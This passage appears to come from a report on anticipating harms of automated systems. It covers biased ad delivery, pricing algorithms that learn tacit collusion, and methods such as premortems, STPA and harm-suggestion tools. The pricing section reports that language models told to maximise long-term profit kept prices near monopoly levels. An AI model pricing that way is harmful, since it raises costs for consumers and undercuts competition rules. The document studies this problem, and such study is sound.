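They also found a second cause with a much larger effect. Facebook favours advertisements that it predicts will be relevant to a user, so an advertisement's content affects who sees it even when the advertiser's settings do not change. Advertisements about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% male, while those about cosmetics could reach one that was over 90% female. Such differences are more worrying for job advertisements. The researchers advertised several kinds of job, specifying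 the same audience for each and asking Facebook to get as many clicks as possible. Their advertisements for work in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

Users' reactions could have caused this, if men clicked on the lumber advertisement and Facebook then showed it to more men. To test this, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the file still contained the picture. Facebook delivered these advertisements differently too. People could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so the software had probably classified the pictures itself and predicted who would be interested.

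The job figures are the most extreme that Ali and colleagues found, and the researchers do not claim that they apply to job advertisements in general. Still, the result shows a weakness in one remedy. To settle a lawsuit, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from choosing an audience by age or gender for housing, jobs and credit. That prevents an employer from excluding women on purpose, but it does not change the delivery software, which produced these differences for advertisers who had excluded nobody.

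### How programs learn to keep prices high

Competition law typically prohibits rival firms from agreeing to keep prices high. It is more lenient toward tacit collusion, in which each firm watches the other and neither cuts its price, partly because people seem to find this very hard to sustain. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether pricing programs could sustain it more easily.

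The study simulated two firms that sold similar products. Each firm's program chose from 15 prices and stored both firms' prices from the previous period, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each of the 3,375 combinations of situation and price, it kept an estimate of the firm's total future profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. This method is called Q-learning. The programs could not communicate, they started with no information about the market, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

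After each period, a program updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this period's profit + δ × the best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, and δ is the weight on the next period's profit relative to this period's. The last term matters most because it lets a rival's later reaction lower the estimated value of a price cut.

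Suppose two petrol stations both charge a high price and each earns $100 a day. One cuts its price on the first day and wins customers from the other. The other then cuts its price too, and both gradually raise their prices again.

| Day | Profit from keeping the high price | Profit from cutting on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $130 |
| 2 | $100 | $70 |
| 3 | $100 | $80 |
| 4 | $100 | $90 |
| 5 | $100 | $100 |
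| Total | $500 | $470 |

A program that considered only the first day would cut its price. But if each day counts 95% as much as the day before, keeping the high price forever is worth $2,000 and cutting it once is worth about $1,975. Suppose the program at first mistakenly estimates the cut's value at $2,050. If its other estimates are right and α is 0.15, trying the cut once lowers that estimate to about $2,039, and seven tries bring it below $2,000. After that, the program normally keeps the high price. When the other station responds on the second day, its program is charging the price with the highest estimate after a rival's recent cut, with no wish to punish anyone.

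Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale from 0%, the level under ordinary competition, to 100%, the level if the firms acted as a monopoly. The programs reached 70% to 90%, depending on how they learned. In the version they studied most closely, the average was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices could mean that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, or that they had failed to learn how to compete. The difference matters because a firm would soon replace a program that was losing money by failing to compete. To test this, the researchers let the programs settle and then forced one of them to cut its price for one period. In a typical case, both firms had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make, when the competitive price was about 1.47. The other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. In most cases, prices returned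 to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

The researchers also reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits. When the next period's profit counted only 35% as much as the current period's, the 85% fell to 16%, and most of that 16% could be due to the programs having only 15 prices to choose from. This is strong evidence that the programs' estimates were keeping prices high, with the same effect as a fear of retaliation.

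### Whether the simulations apply to real markets

The main practical objection is that the programs learn slowly. In one typical setting they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if a firm changed its prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms can train programs before using them. But they acknowledge that the simulated market was simple and that the firms used the same kind of program. When they let a firm enter and leave the market at random, the programs reached less than 60%, and a price cut was often profitable. In a separate article, Calvano and colleagues concluded that the risk is real but its seriousness is hard to assess.

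Other economists, including den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, have objected that competitors could easily exploit such programs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, accept that the long training and the risk of exploitation are obstacles to using Q-learning, but argue that language models avoid both. They had language models set prices in a similar simulated market. They instructed each model, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation, or revealing that a computer was setting the rival's prices. The models quickly raised prices well above the competitive level. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those they started with.

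Small changes to the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager who writes "focus on long-term profit" is making a design choice, though it hardly looks like one because the instruction doesn't mention competitors.

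Fish and colleagues also studied the reasoning that the models wrote before choosing a price. Under the first version, the models wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected the price, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a simulation and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars. The model then set a substantially higher price. The researchers cite Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with high cognitive skills tend to keep prices high while less skilled ones undercut their rivals. The models may therefore be doing what good pricing managers already do, and any firm that can afford a subscription can use them.

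This answers the objection about training time, but the market is still simulated. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of stations using it, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing behaviour. Most of the changes they found occurred around 2017.

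Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't. For example, an owner who expects a good year may be more willing to spend the money. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one station. They found that the software increased margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

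In their 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that in areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software, and rose by 28% when both did. This is a small sum for a driver. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 28% increase in that margin adds about 2 cents a litre, or just over €1 for a 50-litre tank. Drivers would not notice the increase, or would probably attribute it to the price of oil.

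This pattern fits what Calvano and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove that the stations' software had learned to punish price cuts. Nobody outside the companies knows how the software worked, and Assad and colleagues had to infer who was using it. Clark and Ershov, two of those researchers, write only that adoption "may have softened competition".

### What designers could have checked before release

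The manufacturer of the health-care program could have found the harm before finishing the program, using data it probably already had. It could have grouped past patients by number of illnesses and compared spending on Black and White patients within each group. The result would not have surprised a specialist, since Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs.

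But the manufacturer would have had to ask whether cost was an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the program, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. The same paper warns that ethical reviews can miss such errors if they begin only after a team has trained and validated its model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now includes a question for developers about whether the target is an appropriate proxy, but it uses cost as its example, so it benefits from hindsight. The manufacturer would also have needed data on race. Leaving race out of a program's inputs is a common precaution against discrimination, but a company that deleted it from its records altogether could not have found this disparity.

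An advertising platform could have found part of the problem in advance. Facebook's software treated the nearly invisible pictures differently without any input from users, so the platform could presumably have run sample job advertisements through it and compared the predicted relevance for men and women before showing the advertisements to anyone. The effect of the budget is harder to predict because it depends on what other advertisers bid. An established platform could replay past auctions with a new advertisement added, though real advertisers might change their bids in response. An employer can do neither, and must wait until the advertisement is running to see who gets it. Even then, Facebook did not report the race of the audience, so Ali and colleagues had to devise their own way to estimate it.

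For pricing software, the designers' data may be no help at all. According to the German figures, a petrol station that tested the software as a precaution for a few months before the station across the road had it would have found no change in its margin. The effect appeared only when a competitor, whose plans the first station did not know, adopted software too.

The designers could instead test two copies of their program against each other in a simulation, but both short and long tests might mislead them. Calvano and colleagues took programs that had learned to keep prices high and paired each with a new partner. The programs' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the time that the original learning had taken. In a short test against an unfamiliar rival, a program could therefore seem to compete fairly well even if it would soon stop. A longer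 test would show high profits, which would probably please the designers because they asked the program to maximise profit. To notice a problem, they would have to force a price cut and watch how the programs responded, and few companies have a reason to run that test.

Some harms involve even more parties. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit biases in the language models that shopped for consumers. Consumers lost out, even though the platforms and sellers had no agreement with each other. The shopping model's developers could have tested it for biases, but the tests would not have shown how platforms and sellers would adapt to those biases.

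Regulators have one advantage. Calvano and colleagues suggest that they could demand the programs of all the firms in a market and run them together in a realistic simulation, a test that is impossible with human managers. But a regulator would normally do this only after it suspected something, and by then customers might have been paying the higher prices for years.

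## Trials of structured foresight methods

The manufacturer of the health-care program probably had the data to find the disparity before release, but someone first had to think of looking for it. Several methods are meant to prompt a team to consider such questions before it builds a system. Some come from project management and others from safety engineering, and the European Union has made one kind compulsory for certain systems. Most experiments on these methods count the ideas people produce, which is much easier than finding out whether those ideas include the harms that later occur.

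An invented example can show how the methods work, but not how well they work. A hospital buys a robot to carry medicines, samples and meals to its wards. The designers set its scheduling software to minimise the average delivery time, measured from a nurse's order until somebody empties the robot's drawer. One afternoon, three wards order medicine at once. Two are close to the pharmacy, 4 and 6 minutes away by robot. The third is the palliative ward, which cares for people with incurable illnesses and is 20 minutes away at the far end of the site.

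Suppose the return trips take no time. If the robot serves the nearest ward first, the wards wait 4, 10 and 30 minutes, or just under 15 on average. If it starts with the palliative ward, that ward waits 20 minutes and the others 24 and 30, or just under 25 on average. The software therefore puts the palliative ward last. If the nearby wards keep ordering, a palliative patient may wait hours for pain relief while the average wait shown to the designers stays low.

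### The premortem

A premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, is a meeting in which a team assumes that its project has failed and then explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) attributes many failures to people's reluctance to voice doubts during planning. *The Pre-Mortem* (Klein, 2003) describes the procedure. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a complete and embarrassing disaster, but not its cause. Everyone writes down possible causes alone, then they take turns reading out one each, starting with the project manager, until all have been read. The project manager uses the combined list to strengthen the plan.

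For the robot, the leader might announce that, a year after the launch, the hospital has sent all its robots back. The engineers will probably write about batteries and lifts. A nurse from the palliative ward may write that medicines came so late that her colleagues went back to fetching them on foot, a problem the team might never think of without her.

The usual crystal ball that shows a failed project doesn't suit this harm very well, because a robot that delivers in 15 minutes on average has succeeded by its designers' measure. The leader could instead say that the robot met its target, the hospital bought ten more, and the director is now apologising to patients' families. The team would then have to explain how the robot hurt someone despite meeting its target.

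In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might. They did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Collins notes in *The premortem* that this result is more modest than the one Klein credits to them in his 2007 article, which says that people who imagine an event has already occurred become 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Klein's number has since spread, and the word "correctly" also appears in *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for people who design learning systems.

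A team that would have listed 10 ways the robot could fail might therefore list 13. The extra three could include the palliative ward, or they could be theft, a flood and a porters' strike.

### Confidence, plausibility and real surprises

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem against other ways of criticising a plan. As Collins describes the experiment, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem group, who imagined that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

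Lower confidence is useful if people start out too confident, as planners usually do. But the students could not know whether the lockdown plan would work, so the experiment doesn't show that their new level of confidence was more accurate. The recovery in confidence could also be a problem, because the robot's designers might solve the battery and lift problems, feel much better, and still leave the palliative ward until last.

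Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who reviewed a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days. Confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining that the plan had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing one in a group, but the sample was too small to conclude that discussion has no effect.

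A better test of foresight needs a plan whose outcome the researchers know but the participants don't. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff ran such a test in 2016, and Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, also covers it. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a new fuse that would set it off near its target instead of on contact.

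A panel of senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 on both. The premortem teams found significantly more good risks and suggested better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had thought of the serious surprises its planners had missed, and the premortem teams did better at this too.

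This is the most relevant result on the premortem because it concerns problems that really happened. But only about 20 teams took part, and they all worked on the same plan for one torpedo, which may have happened to suit the method. The surprises were threats to the project, and the participants knew that kind of project well. The designers of a hospital robot would instead have to foresee harm to patients, on a ward that some of the designers have never visited.

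Evidence from working projects is more plentiful but harder to interpret. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviews 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem, in sessions that typically took about three hours. Of the 425 risks that projects later entered in their official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from later reviews that went through the project one activity at a time.

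The 74% figure is partly a result of the premortem coming first. It was credited with all the obvious risks, and the later reviews could add only what it had missed. The more informative result is that the reviews still found 112 risks, and about the same proportion of them were serious. The registers seem to cover 19 projects. At the average of 34 risks per project premortem, those projects would have produced about 650 risks, so roughly half apparently never reached a register, though some of these were probably duplicates.

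EFCOG concludes that the premortem finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques. But the report compares lists of predicted risks with risk registers, which are also lists of predicted risks. With eight years of records, the contractors could have looked up what went wrong on each project and checked whether anyone had predicted it. Suppose a premortem for the robot lists 34 risks, and five serious problems occur in its first two years, two of which were on the list. The team foresaw 40% of the problems, which can't be worked out from the length of the list. This measure is also imperfect, because it leaves out harms that the team foresaw and prevented.

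In one small trial, 52 army cadets planned timed field exercises in teams and committed fewer fouls after a premortem than after a standard military review of the plan. Fouls are a measure of actual performance, but they are very different from harm to strangers.

The premortem may also lead people to the wrong kind of explanation. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted their success at things like fantasy football or a health goal. Imagining failure made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them blame more of the failure on factors outside their control, such as weather or bad luck, and they did no more to improve their results than other participants. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a design team may behave differently. If a team behaves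 the same way, the robot's designers might blame their imagined disaster on nurses who were slow to empty the drawer.

### Listing the people affected

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, starts from the people a system affects, whereas a premortem starts from the project and may never consider people outside it. The designers list direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, whom it affects although they do not use it. They then ask what each group values and how the design might support or damage it. Friedman's approach combines this conceptual work with studies of the people concerned and of the technology, and designers go back and forth between the three.

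For the robot, the list might begin like this:

| Stakeholder | Relation to the robot | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ward nurses | Direct | The robot beeps until someone empties its drawer, because the clock is still running |
| Pharmacists | Direct | They feel pressed to fill the quick orders first |
| Patients on the palliative ward | Indirect | They wait longest for medicine |
| Visitors on crutches | Indirect | The fastest route goes through the busiest corridor |
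| Porters moving beds | Indirect | The robot calls the lift early and keeps it waiting |

Listing palliative patients separately from other patients reveals the problem the robot causes them. A team that lists only "patients" will conclude that the robot helps them, which is true on average. The method does not ensure that a team will make this distinction, but a team that talks to staff on each ward is more likely to do so.

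One well-known study shows why designers should also ask non-users for their views. In *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006), Friedman and colleagues studied a camera that showed a public plaza live on a large screen in an office. They surveyed 750 people who walked through the plaza and interviewed another 120, some in the office and some outside. Most wanted at least some privacy even in public. More women than men had concerns, and the women raised them equally whether they were watching or being watched, while the men's answers depended on which side of the camera they were on. A designer who asked only the men in the office would have got a misleading answer. However, people were reacting to a camera that was already running, and it is harder to object to a robot that has only been presented in slides.

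Consequence scanning is a shorter exercise for teams that release software in frequent small steps. The British think tank Doteveryone published it in 2019. The team asks what the intended and unintended consequences of a feature might be, which good ones it wants to pursue, and which bad ones it wants to reduce. It then sorts the consequences into those it can act on, those it can only influence, and those it can only monitor. The robot's designers can act on the beeping by changing the alarm. They can only influence how the hospital uses the time its porters save. They may be tempted to list the robot's effect on the palliative ward as something to monitor, although they could fix it by giving the robot a different objective.

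People may also fail to foresee how a machine will change their own work. Andrews cites a hospital that introduced a computer system for entering doctors' orders to reduce medical errors. Significantly more patients died afterwards, because the system did not work as expected in practice. He recommends that designers break an existing practice down into the equipment, the skills and rules that people need to use it, and what the practice means to them. A robot that takes over a hospital porter's round replaces only the equipment, which is the trolley. The porter also knows to tell a nurse if someone looks distressed, and some patients may value the visit as company.

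Software can now suggest stakeholders and harms, so neither method depends on the team's memory alone. In *Farsight* (2024), users of one such tool listed more harms, but not more likely or more severe ones.

### Hazard analysis

Lists of people and effects don't show how the harm would come about. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working this out step by step. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for systems in which an accident can happen even when every part works correctly. Both the robot and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner are systems of this kind.

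The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines a loss as harm to anything stakeholders value, so it can include a leak of private information as well as an injury. The robot's designers can therefore include ethical harms at this step, and might write "a patient suffers avoidable pain" beside "the robot injures someone". They then list the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. One hazard would be "pain relief has not reached a patient by the time it is due".

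Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Nurses send orders to the scheduling software, the software sends the robot to a ward, and the robot reports its position and when its drawer is empty. A hospital manager sees the average delivery time and can change the software's settings.

The team then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard categories, and for the command "go to the palliative ward" they might give the following results:

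| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | Nearby orders keep arriving, so the robot never sets out |
| The software gives it in the wrong situation | The robot arrives when no nurse is free, and strong painkillers sit in a corridor |
| The software gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot goes only after several short trips, when the dose is overdue |
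| The software stops it too soon or continues it too long | A new order calls the robot away before a nurse has opened the drawer |

Finally, the team looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. The software may put the palliative ward last because it has data on distances and order times but not on what the medicine is for. The manager may not correct this because the average doesn't show it. Designers could address the first problem by adding each dose's due time to the order form, and the second by showing the manager the longest wait on each ward.

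STPA is more thorough than a premortem, and it doesn't require anyone to think of the palliative ward at the start. The team only has to ask what happens if the robot comes late. Its weak point is the first step, where the team must decide which outcomes count as losses, because STPA can only show how those losses might arise. If the designers list only injuries and damage to property, they may work carefully through every command and conclude that a late robot is an inconvenience.

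Leveson and Thomas say that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA has found every scenario the older methods found and many more. They also mention evaluations in which analysts studied a system without knowing it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good way to test a method, and the torpedo experiment used the same idea. But Leveson developed STPA, and a summary of its successes does not show how often analysts using it missed an accident.

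A method can also fail because nobody uses it. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) notes that teams sometimes skip structured analysis because they lack experience or interest, or think they lack time. The robot has dozens of commands, so answering four questions about each one takes a long time.

### Ethical risks and requirements

Two standards try to make assessing ethical harms a routine part of this sort of engineering. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, extends ordinary risk assessment to ethical harms, which it defines as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. Designers go through a list of hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and loss of trust, estimate the risk of each for their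 own robot, and decide how to reduce it.

Loss of trust would be a good starting point for the delivery robot. If nurses on the palliative ward stop relying on the robot, they may keep a private stock of medicines, which brings its own risks. Unfair waiting times fit the list less obviously, so a team that treats the list as complete could miss them. The researchers whom Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford criticised similarly looked for harms like the ones they had read about.

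In *RoboTed* (2020), Winfield and Winkle applied this kind of assessment to an imaginary toy bear and reported that considering ethical risks led to changes in its design. This shows that two people who know the method well can use it on a robot they invented. Because no children have played with the bear, the study cannot show whether the assessment would predict actual harms to them.

IEEE 7000, an international standard from 2021, covers a longer stretch of the design process. A team first explores the context in which people will use the system. It then asks stakeholders which values are at stake, ranks those values, and turns them into ethical requirements and then into testable technical requirements. The team must also keep its reasoning open to the stakeholders. For the robot, the value might be equal care. The ethical requirement could be that no ward regularly waits much longer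 than the others for urgent medicine, and the technical requirement could be that each ward receives 95% of its urgent orders within 25 minutes.

Uber skipped this last step for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. But a requirement also makes any mistake in its wording permanent. If nurses on the palliative ward rarely mark orders as urgent because nearly all their orders are urgent, the robot could meet the 25-minute requirement without fixing the old problem.

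### Required and realistic performance

The designers may decide to solve that with a machine-learning model that reads each order and predicts how urgent it is. They then need to ask whether any model could do this well enough. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) argues that some ideas for AI systems are flawed before anyone writes code, because the use requires better performance than a model can realistically deliver. For example, moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for transcribing voicemail but not for court transcripts, which need the exact words.

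Saxena and colleagues collected 774 cases. They found 478 incidents in databases and research papers, left out deliberate misuse, and merged similar incidents into 261 cases of harm. They then added 64 widely used applications and 449 case studies from industry. Five researchers labelled possible causes and met weekly for a year to reduce them to seven factors. Each factor became a three-by-three grid, with colours showing the level of risk.

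The three main grids cover performance against what the task needs, differences in performance between groups, and the severity of errors. The other four help a team fill these in. Two cover the quality of the data and important facts that the data leave out, and two cover how well people tolerate errors and how easily they can notice and correct them.

On the first grid, the urgency model needs excellent performance because a mistake could leave someone in pain. The designers should expect only moderate performance, because nurses write orders in shorthand and the orders don't include the patient's level of pain. That puts the idea in the highest-risk corner. It looks worse on the second grid, because a patient with dementia may be unable to describe pain, so the model could perform worst for the people who most need it. A button that lets the nurse mark a dose as overdue would be cheaper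 and probably better.

The approach is less helpful with the original harm, because the scheduling software made no errors and minimised the average as instructed. Saxena and colleagues define performance broadly, as how well a model does a task that fulfils a human need. The scheduler performs badly by that definition, but a team could use the grid to identify this only after recognising that the need was timely pain relief for everyone.

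The method is also poorly suited to rare harms. Saxena and colleagues judged an idea's risk by whether it consistently or frequently added to the existing risk, and they treat a driver who follows faulty directions off a collapsed bridge as an isolated case. This test is sensible for choosing between product ideas, but it would give little weight to a rare case such as a cat on a vacuum cleaner.

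The evidence for the grids is mostly retrospective. The researchers derived them from harms that had already happened, so the grids ought to fit such harms well. They asked about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers for feedback and tested the grids against counterexamples. They then applied the grids themselves to six more case studies, which they call a preliminary assessment. Hindsight bias may also have made the red corner look more obvious than it would to a team with funding for a new idea. A prospective test would have teams fill in the grids for new projects, seal the results and open them a few years later.

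### Impact assessments

Organisations can skip these methods unless someone requires them, and the results can go unread. An impact assessment, however, produces a document that others can read. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to do an assessment, who should take part and what to record, including the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It also calls for repeating the assessment when the system or its use changes, for example when a hospital moves a ward.

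The EU's AI Act goes further for some high-risk systems. Under Article 27, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how such a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The same rule applies to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator of the results.

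This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which are the ones Article 27 covers.

Even then, the hospital might not need an assessment for its robot. Annex III includes systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, but it doesn't mention deliveries. Scheduling medicine deliveries is not usually a medical decision, yet when the robot is busy, its software in effect decides who gets pain relief first. The duty to carry out an assessment falls on the organisation that uses the system. The hospital knows which patients are on the distant ward, but the manufacturer chose the robot's objective months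 earlier, and neither may know enough to see how that objective affects those patients.

Critics worry that such assessments become paperwork. The hospital could write that the robot affects "patients and staff", that the main risk is "occasional delay" and that "nurses can contact the pharmacy at any time". These statements are true and would satisfy a hurried reader, even if nobody had thought about the palliative ward. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), argues that companies' wish to make money and avoid liability will weaken assessments that are supposed to make them think about harm early. A company's lawyers have reason to prefer "occasional delay" to a precise prediction that could later appear in court. A developer of medical software told Vakkuri and colleagues that strict rules made the team think about ethics even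 less, which suggests that the problem can arise without bad faith.

Despite this worry, Selbst argues that the documents are still worth having. Even if they do little to change the first products, they let outsiders learn how companies make these decisions, and regulators can use that knowledge to write better rules. A written assessment also makes it harder to claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen a harm, whether the document mentions the harm or omits it when a competent team would have included it. These benefits help the patients of later robots more than those of the first one.

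The hospital could make its assessment harder to fill with vague phrases by setting a measurable limit for each risk and naming who must act if it is exceeded. For example, it might state that the palliative ward will wait no more than 25 minutes for nine out of ten doses, and that the chief pharmacist will take the robot off medicine rounds if it misses this target two weeks in a row. That prediction is much easier to disprove than "occasional delay". If the hospital also publishes each ward's waiting times, a nurse on a distant ward can check them against her own watch.

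## Trials of software that suggests harms to designers

The hospital robot's designers may never meet a nurse from the palliative ward, who could tell them what they have overlooked. In the last few years, researchers have built software that suggests harms to such a team. One technique is to describe the planned system to a language model and ask whom it might affect and how. Another is to search records of past incidents for cases that resemble the new system. A language model can suggest harms that nobody has recorded, including some that would never happen. The records are limited to incidents that did happen, though perhaps with very different products. Designers can use either technique before they build anything, whereas an audit needs a finished model.

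### A grid of stakeholders and failures

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name, short for Anticipating Harms of AI. The user describes an AI system and the setting in which people will use it. The tool writes a short story, or vignette, for each combination of a stakeholder and a common kind of AI failure. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and a language model then add the harms that might follow.

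With the model that predicts how urgent hospital orders are, one vignette might concern a patient whose urgent order the model rates as routine, and another a pharmacist who gets a stream of routine orders rated as urgent. A grid of ten stakeholders and six kinds of failure has 60 combinations, including many that a tired team would skip. But the grid only includes harms caused by failures. The robot's original scheduling software worked as intended when it left the palliative ward until last, so the grid would leave out that harm unless someone added "works as intended" to the list of failures.

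*Farsight*, which builds on the work of Buçinca and colleagues, reports that they evaluated their tool by interviewing researchers in responsible AI, the field that studies how to develop AI without harming people. These specialists can judge whether a list of harms is worth reading, but their work already involves thinking about harm, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a team without that focus would respond.

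*ECHO* (2025) also gives the same vignettes to crowd workers and a language model. Each picks at most two harms from a fixed list, and the software keeps those that at least half chose. If no harm has a clear majority, it keeps the most popular one and any within 5% of it. This removes careless answers, but a majority vote is a poor way to find a hidden harm. Suppose ten people read about a late dose of medicine, and nine choose "physical harm" while one, who has nursed a dying parent, chooses "loss of dignity". The software would discard the only answer the designers might not have thought of themselves.

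### Suggestions while someone writes a prompt

*Farsight* describes a tool of the same name for people who build applications by writing prompts, which are instructions for a language model. Its developers first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it did. The developers therefore put the tool inside the program where people write prompts, so that nobody has to remember to open it.

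When someone runs a prompt, the tool converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares these numbers with those for more than 3,000 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. A warning symbol becomes more prominent if many reports are similar. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the most similar reports and possible uses of the application, written by a language model and sorted into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. Another click opens a tree that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people each use affects, then to the harms. The user can edit or delete any branch and ask for more.

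The developers tested the software with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Participants first spent up to 10 minutes listing, without help, harms that an email summariser could cause. They were then randomly assigned one of three aids, with 14 people per aid, and used it to list harms from a program that detects toxic text. Finally, they had up to 10 minutes to list harms from an article summariser, again without help.

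| Aid used between the two unaided tasks | Average change in the number of harms listed |
|---|---|
| Full tool | +2.42 |
| Tool without the tree | +3.00 |
| Written guide and list of harm types | −0.14 |

People who had used either version of the tool apparently learned something they could apply without it a few minutes later. The trial did not test whether this lasted longer. In another comparison, 28 participants used both the guide and one version of the tool, and listed about four more harms with the tool than with the guide. That result is less impressive because the count includes harms that the tool wrote and the participants merely accepted.

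Seven specialists, including four of the paper's authors, rated 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid had produced them. They found no significant difference between the aids on either measure, but they agreed so little with each other that the ratings could easily have missed a real difference in quality. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three of them rated the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

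The developers reply that the raters disagree because their backgrounds differ, and that more or better raters would not remove the disagreement. This seems fair for severity, but someone could check the likelihood ratings by releasing the summariser and counting how often each harm occurs.

Before using an aid, most participants started from what could go wrong inside the application, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use it and for what. The full tool had the strongest effect on whether they considered people who never use the application, harms that lead to other harms, and harms that occur when everything works. The palliative patients' long wait is of this last type, so for finding hidden consequences, the kinds of harm participants considered may matter more than the number.

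### Uses and their legal risk

Designers can't foresee the harm from a use they haven't thought of. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) therefore asked GPT-4 for uses of facial recognition in 46 areas, such as education and farming. For each use, the model had to state the purpose, what the technology would do, who would operate it and whom it would affect. It produced 138 uses and marked eight as unlikely, including one that tracked people's carbon footprints. The researchers used a second prompt to sort the uses by their risk class under the EU's AI Act. This put 10 in the prohibited class, 66 in the high-risk class and 62 in the limited or low-risk class.

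The list included 72 of the 75 uses that the researchers collected from 97 papers, counting loose matches. Sixteen uses on the list did not appear in any of the 3 million papers they searched. Twelve developers and 13 compliance experts then assessed the uses. In 94.5% of cases, most of the experts who rated a use agreed with GPT-4's risk class.

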